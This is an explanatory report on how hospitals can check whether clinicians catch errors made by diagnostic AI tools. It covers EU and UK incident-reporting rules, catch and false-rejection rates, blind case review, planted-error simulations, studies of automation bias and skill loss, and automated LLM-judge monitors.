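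Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. For AI in medical devices, however, it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. Some overlaps remain, and the European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to settle the details, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

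Existing device rules therefore cover a missed clot. A manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, or 2 if it threatens public health. Manufacturers in Great Britain have had the same deadlines since June 2025.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices as medical software. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that the rules cover monitoring after a product goes on sale. Clinicians in England and Wales report device problems through the Yellow Card website to the MHRA, which can act against a product. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own reporting centres. NHS staff in England also record safety events in Learn from Patient Safety Events, a national service the NHS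 uses to learn how care went wrong.

### Chatbots and other software that isn't a device

If the woman's doctor had used a general-purpose chatbot, most of these duties wouldn't apply. The company that makes it probably doesn't sell it as a medical device, so it wouldn't have a device manufacturer's duty to investigate or report problems. Makers of clinical decision support that meets FDA's criteria for exemption don't have that duty either. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but they can report a missed clot only if they hear about it.

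The hospital can still record the case internally, tell the company and send a report to a Patient Safety Organization. If the company promotes the chatbot for diagnosis, the hospital also has reason to tell the device regulator, since the product may need regulating. A hospital can also close part of the gap by approving one chatbot for clinical questions and signing a contract that requires the vendor to investigate errors, give notice of model changes and keep logs. The hospital would have far less influence over a chatbot that a doctor uses through a free account on their phone.

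### Why clinicians don't report

Incident reporting was a problem long before AI. Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Almost all knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of the doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of the nurses. Near misses and harm that developed slowly were among the events respondents were least likely to report. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, which 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses mentioned.

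The survey is old and wasn't about AI, but AI errors probably make these problems worse. Once a doctor has overridden a wrong answer, the patient is safe and the event feels finished. The doctor may also blame their own prompt or assume that LLM mistakes are normal. Someone who used an unapproved chatbot would have to admit using it to report the error, and may be afraid to. Hospitals can reduce that fear by promising not to discipline staff for honest reports, though they can't promise to overlook recklessness.

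Feedback gives people a reason to report again, and it can be brief. A doctor who reads "Three other wards reported the same thing, and we've stopped the tool from suggesting discharge" knows that a five-minute report made a difference. If the committee decides to do nothing, it should tell the doctor so, explain why, and give them a chance to object. CHAI offers hospitals a template for this kind of reply.

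Better feedback will probably raise the number of reports even if the tool hasn't changed. If managers treat every rise as a failure, staff will soon learn to stop reporting. The patient-safety team should record the dates of reporting campaigns and software updates together, and avoid starting a campaign in the same week as an update.

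## Measuring whether the oversight works

Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so a hospital that wants to know how many errors its clinicians miss also has to review AI outputs that nobody questioned.

A signature on every output doesn't help, because a doctor can sign without reading. The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians decide not to follow, isn't much better. Suppose two hospitals both have an override rate of 2%, and every override is correct:

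| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians override | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 0 | 80 |

An override rate alone doesn't show whether oversight works. A hospital with an accurate tool and excellent reviewers can have the same rate as one with a poor tool and reviewers who miss four errors in five. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that clinicians overrode 12% to 38% of alerts in the four studies that reported a figure, but those percentages alone don't show whether the alerts were wrong. A sudden change in the override rate is still a good reason to investigate.

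### What to measure instead

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs that clinicians reject or correct, divided by all wrong outputs | Errors are reaching patients |
| False rejection rate | Correct outputs that clinicians reject, divided by all correct outputs | Good advice is going to waste |
| Time per check | Time from opening the output to deciding what to do | Very short checks may mean skimming |
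| Time to resolve an escalation | Time from noticing the disagreement to settling it | Senior staff are too busy to respond |

The catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Rejecting good advice can do a lot of damage. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. (Chanda and colleagues' two reliance measures are narrower, since they cover only cases where either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both.)

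When a hospital measures how long escalated disagreements take to settle, it should look at the slowest cases as well as the median. If nine disagreements took 20 minutes and one took six hours, the median is still 20 minutes, even though one patient may have been in danger for six hours.

The hospital also needs to calculate each measure separately for each patient group, because an average can hide differences between groups in both the tool's accuracy and how well reviewers check it. For example, reviewers might catch 75% of the tool's errors for patients who speak the hospital's main language but only 40% for patients who need an interpreter.

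### Reviewing past cases blind

One way to get these figures is to have experienced clinicians re-examine a sample of real cases:

1. Pick past outputs at random, including ones that doctors accepted.
2. Remove the AI output, the first doctor's conclusion and everything that happened later.
3. Ask two experienced clinicians to read each record separately and write down a diagnosis and next step.
4. Settle the right answer, using later scans and test results where they exist.
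5. Compare that answer with the AI output and with what the first doctor did.

Overrides are rare, so it makes sense to review all of them and only a sample of the acceptances. Suppose doctors overrode 20 of 1,000 outputs:

| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20 | 980 |
| Outputs reviewed | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs found | 15 | 8 |
| Estimated wrong outputs in total | 15 | 39 |

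If 8 in a sample of 200 accepted outputs were wrong, about 39 of all 980 accepted outputs were wrong. The tool therefore made about 54 errors, and doctors caught 15 of them (28%). They also rejected 5 of roughly 946 correct outputs (0.5%). Because the estimate of 39 rests on only eight errors, the true catch rate could be between about 17% and 43%. Even 43% is poor, and doctors' low catch rate could not be inferred from the 2% override rate.

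This method uses real patients and working conditions, but it is slow. It also misses some errors, because a patient whose clot the hospital overlooked may go to a different hospital the next day.

### Planting errors in simulated cases

A hospital can get a faster answer by inventing cases, putting errors into some of the AI outputs, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should run the test in a training copy of the record system and never in live care, because a doctor who missed a planted error there could injure a real patient.

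Errors planted in AI outputs to test reviewers should resemble those in the hospital's own incident reports, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation or a failure to mention a swollen calf. Most of the outputs should be correct, both to measure how often reviewers reject correct ones and to stop them from distrusting everything. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians on 12 cases, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants were told that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

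Suppose reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. If 5% of the tool's real outputs are wrong, there are 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs, and the number that get through depends on the true catch rate:

| Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 83% (top of the interval) | About 8 |
| 70% | 15 |
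| 52% (bottom of the interval) | 24 |

The interval is calculated as if each planted error were an independent test. If one careless reviewer accounts for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is greater. Estimates for small groups are even less precise. If five of the errors concerned pregnant women and reviewers caught three, the interval for that group would run from about 23% to 88%.

Testing each reviewer alone at a screen misses problems that arise only around other people, such as a colleague's influence. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment with doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit. The doctors stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but not every time, and a human colleague could persuade a minority of them to follow an unsafe one. Junior doctors escalated more often than senior doctors.

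### Why people may do better in a test than at work

Reviewers in a test expect to find errors, and nobody interrupts them. The errors are also more frequent than in real work, which keeps reviewers alert. Making them as rare as they are on the ward takes more staff time. At an error rate of 5%, a test with 30 errors would need 600 cases, which would take 30 hours to review at three minutes per case. At 25%, it would need 120 cases and six hours.

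A test can also make reviewers look worse than they are, because a doctor can't examine the calf of an invented patient. Using both methods is therefore worthwhile. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but the blinded review of real cases shows they catch 28%, the hospital should plan around the lower rate, at which 36 of the 50 errors would get through. The gap between the two results also suggests that staff can recognize the errors but something about the working day stops them.

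### Errors the AI caused and errors that would have happened anyway

The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* can separate errors the AI caused from errors that would have happened anyway. Eight pathologists read the same 658 cases both with and without the AI, called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In those 120:

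| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong without AI | 4 | 82 |

Pathologists caught the AI's error in 26 of 120 readings (22%). Without AI, they had been right in only 34 of the same readings (28%), so these were hard cases, and the wrong predictions made the results somewhat worse. Of the 93 answers that matched the AI's error, only 12 had been right without it.

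Even the 12 may overstate the harm, because some of those answers might have changed without the AI. Pathologists don't always give the same answer to the same slide a month later, and in another 20 readings a pathologist went from right to wrong although the AI's prediction was correct. Still, 12 of the 34 correct answers is a large share to lose, and a less accurate tool would put many more at risk.

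Wrongly rejecting the AI led to far more wrong diagnoses in this trial than wrongly accepting it. Pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of the 5,144 readings where the prediction was correct, a false rejection rate of 6.7%. They were also more accurate and faster with AI, taking a median of 76 seconds instead of 95, so a shorter check isn't necessarily careless.

Whether the pathologists' oversight succeeded depends on the standard. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible standards: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone. The pathologists met only the second, since they were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with AI, while the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time. PulmoFoundation's developers ran the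 trial, and its four tasks don't cover everything a pathologist does, so a hospital would need its own figures before concluding that its pathologists make diagnoses less accurate.

Hospitals can use the same design by having some reviewers read the simulated cases without AI. Suppose reviewers with AI miss 9 of the 30 planted errors, and similar reviewers without AI get 6 of those 30 cases wrong. The AI then probably accounts for about three of the misses. Training people to question the AI might prevent those three, but the other six require a better test or a specialist.

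### Whether clinicians notice that a tool has failed

Schlicker's team tested whether people would notice if an AI tool became unreliable. The 48 participants, 38% of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

The participants' own accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

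Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this didn't protect them. In the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers hadn't become significantly less accurate, so they were replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in themselves also fell before their trust in the AI did.

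This is evidence against relying on an independent opinion as the main defence against a failing tool. However, the experiment was small and gave participants almost no information beyond the sound and a picture of it. The researchers deliberately mismatched the two in the last ten recordings. Recording an opinion first still helps with measurement, because without those first answers nobody could have measured how much the AI reduced accuracy.

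Seeing what happens to patients may not help either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled each patient as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug, but the labels were meaningless in both experiments. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

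| | Drug works equally for everyone (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for each label, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
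| Correct rating for both labels | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and 16 of them recovered. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but 16 recoveries after treatment look like success, and the seven untreated patients are easy to forget. Someone has to compare the two groups to see that the drug does nothing.

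The physicians' attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely they followed the labels, so a staff survey about trust in a tool is a poor substitute for a test. The task was artificial and concerned treatment, not diagnosis. The researchers also think physicians would probably have paid more attention to the results if they had known the AI was experimental. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that experience on the ward will correct misplaced trust.

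### How many hospitals keep checking

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes a review of 12 clinical AI deployments but doesn't name the review's authors or journal. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent."

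That goes further than the finding, because a team may monitor a tool carefully and leave the monitoring out of a paper about the tool's accuracy. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, another review, found that studies often report the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and selectively. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* also cites a figure suggesting that 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring in 2024, based on a national sample. But most of those hospitals lacked continuous checks for declining performance, and monitoring a tool isn't the same as measuring whether its reviewers catch errors.

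*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service and found that local testing, staff preparation, and plans for monitoring and stopping the tools were less complete at launch than data protection and purchasing. A practical response is to ask a hospital for its latest catch rate and when it was measured.

### Workload, fatigue and loss of skill

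BMJ Future Health (2026) argues that relying on clinicians to check AI rests on a fragile assumption, because they are already caring for patients "at the limits of time and attention." If clinicians catch few AI errors, the cause may therefore be a staffing problem. Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. If reviewers catch errors in a quiet room but miss them on the ward, the missing condition is most likely time.

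Fatigue probably makes clinicians worse at checking AI diagnoses, but there is little direct evidence. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness and competing demands to make the task harder than it was in their experiment, which tested neither. A hospital could compare the share of planted errors that clinicians catch at the start and end of night shifts. It would need about 90 planted errors at each time to reliably detect a fall from 70% to 50%, so most hospitals would have to pool their results with others.

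Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In the best-known study, endoscopists working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after its use became routine than before, but the study can't rule out other causes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent opinion may help doctors keep their skills, though it takes more time. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason to keep the practice even where it doesn't improve accuracy today, but their experiment was far too short to test it.

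Skill loss can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly before a tool arrives. Three years later, they get 78% right with the tool and 70% without it. The tool adds eight points to their current unaided performance, but patients get slightly fewer correct diagnoses than before the hospital bought it. To detect this, the hospital has to test its doctors without AI before launch and repeat the test every year, using new cases of similar difficulty.

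### Automated monitors

Software can check far more outputs than people can. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used one language model to grade another's answers to patients' questions about their procedures, and the judge's grades closely matched physicians' grades. The researchers propose using a judge like this to pick out doubtful or risky answers for people to review, but not to replace physicians. Answers about a procedure are easier to grade than diagnoses, so a hospital would have to test a judge on diagnoses before using it to check them.

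In the example where 15 errors per 1,000 outputs get through, suppose a software monitor checks every output the doctors accepted. It flags 9 of the 15 errors, along with about 48 correct outputs. A second clinician then has 57 cases to check instead of nearly 1,000. If that clinician catches 70% of the nine flagged errors, they stop about six more errors and nine still get through. The monitor will help less if it tends to miss the same errors as the doctors. Doctors may also check less carefully once they know software will check after them, so the hospital should measure their catch rate again after installing the monitor.

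A simpler way to monitor a tool is to count how often it suggests each diagnosis. If it usually lists a clot for 10% of breathless patients and the figure drops to 5% in the week after an update, someone should find out why. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow thousands of cases, should share the responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

### Acting on the results

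Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how many missed errors it will tolerate. Fifteen per 1,000 may be acceptable for mild rashes but not for clots. If the limit for clots is 5 per 1,000 and the tool makes 50 errors per 1,000, reviewers need to catch at least 90% of them. Catching 27 of 30 planted errors wouldn't establish that rate, because the true rate could easily be lower, so reviewers would have to catch all 30.

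| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors when they have time but miss them when busy or tired | Add reviewers, or give each one fewer outputs to check |
| Most misses involve one diagnosis or one group of patients | Stop using the tool for those cases and keep it for the others |
| Reviewers with enough time and the full record still miss too many dangerous errors | Stop relying on human review, and require a separate test or suspend the tool |
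| Clinicians do worse with the tool than without it | Withdraw it from that task |
| The AI alone makes fewer serious errors than clinicians using it, on the hospital's own patients | Stop treating routine review as a way to improve accuracy, and test other safeguards |

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems, because the 15 errors that got past the first are probably the hardest to spot. If second reviewers caught a third of them rather than 70%, ten would remain instead of four or five, and at two minutes a check the hospital would have spent 33 hours to stop five errors. The hospital can estimate the second reviewers' catch rate in advance by giving other reviewers the nine planted errors that the first reviewers missed, mixed in with correct outputs.

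A hospital that stops relying on human review no longer counts a doctor's approval as protection against the AI tool's errors, though doctors still see the patients and make the decisions. To avoid missing clots, for example, the hospital could require a scan before any breathless patient with a swollen calf goes home, even when the doctor and the AI agree on pneumonia.
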